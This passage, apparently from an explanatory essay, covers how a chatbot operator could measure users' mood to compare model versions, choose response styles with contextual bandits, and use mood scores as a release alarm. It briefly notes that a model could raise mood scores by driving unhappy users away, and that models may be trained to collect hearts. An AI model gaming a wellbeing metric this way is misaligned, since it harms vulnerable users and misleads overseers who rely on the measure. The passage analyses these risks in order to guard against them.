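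Comparing versions is much more practical. A version affects every reply for a month, so it should have a larger effect than a single reply. If the operator randomises people to versions, it also doesn't need to know the probability of anything the model wrote. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 20,000 completed questionnaires would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. Real differences may be smaller, since the trial that steered models towards or away from relationships found almost no average effect on emotional health. The operator would also have to check whether one version lost more of its unhappy users.

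*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) offers a compromise between the two. A system first uses plentiful short-term feedback to learn a small set of reasonable styles, then uses scarce long-term feedback to choose a style for each user. It logs the probability of its choices at both levels. In an invented example where 49 of 50 parameters could be learned from short-term feedback, this cut the long-term data needed by about 98%. For a mood reward, the operator might randomise Ruth's chatbot between a consoling style and a more challenging one each month. But if the developer had trained every style to collect hearts, the operator could only use the long-term feedback to choose the least bad style.

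Bias matters less when the mood score is used as an alarm than when it is used as a reward. If people who answer the questionnaire are always 2 points happier than those who don't, the average will be wrong every month, but a sudden change will still be visible. Keeping a random 5% of users on the old version would show whether the change came from the update or from something that affected everybody, such as winter or a recession. The operator should watch the response rate as closely as the scores, since a model could improve the scores by driving unhappy people away.

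The alarm would become less reliable if the operator used it to choose between many candidate versions. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that their heart predictor scores badly, alongside other checks. Doing that once or twice is harmless, but an operator who tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best mood estimate is optimising against the estimate, even without using it as a training reward.
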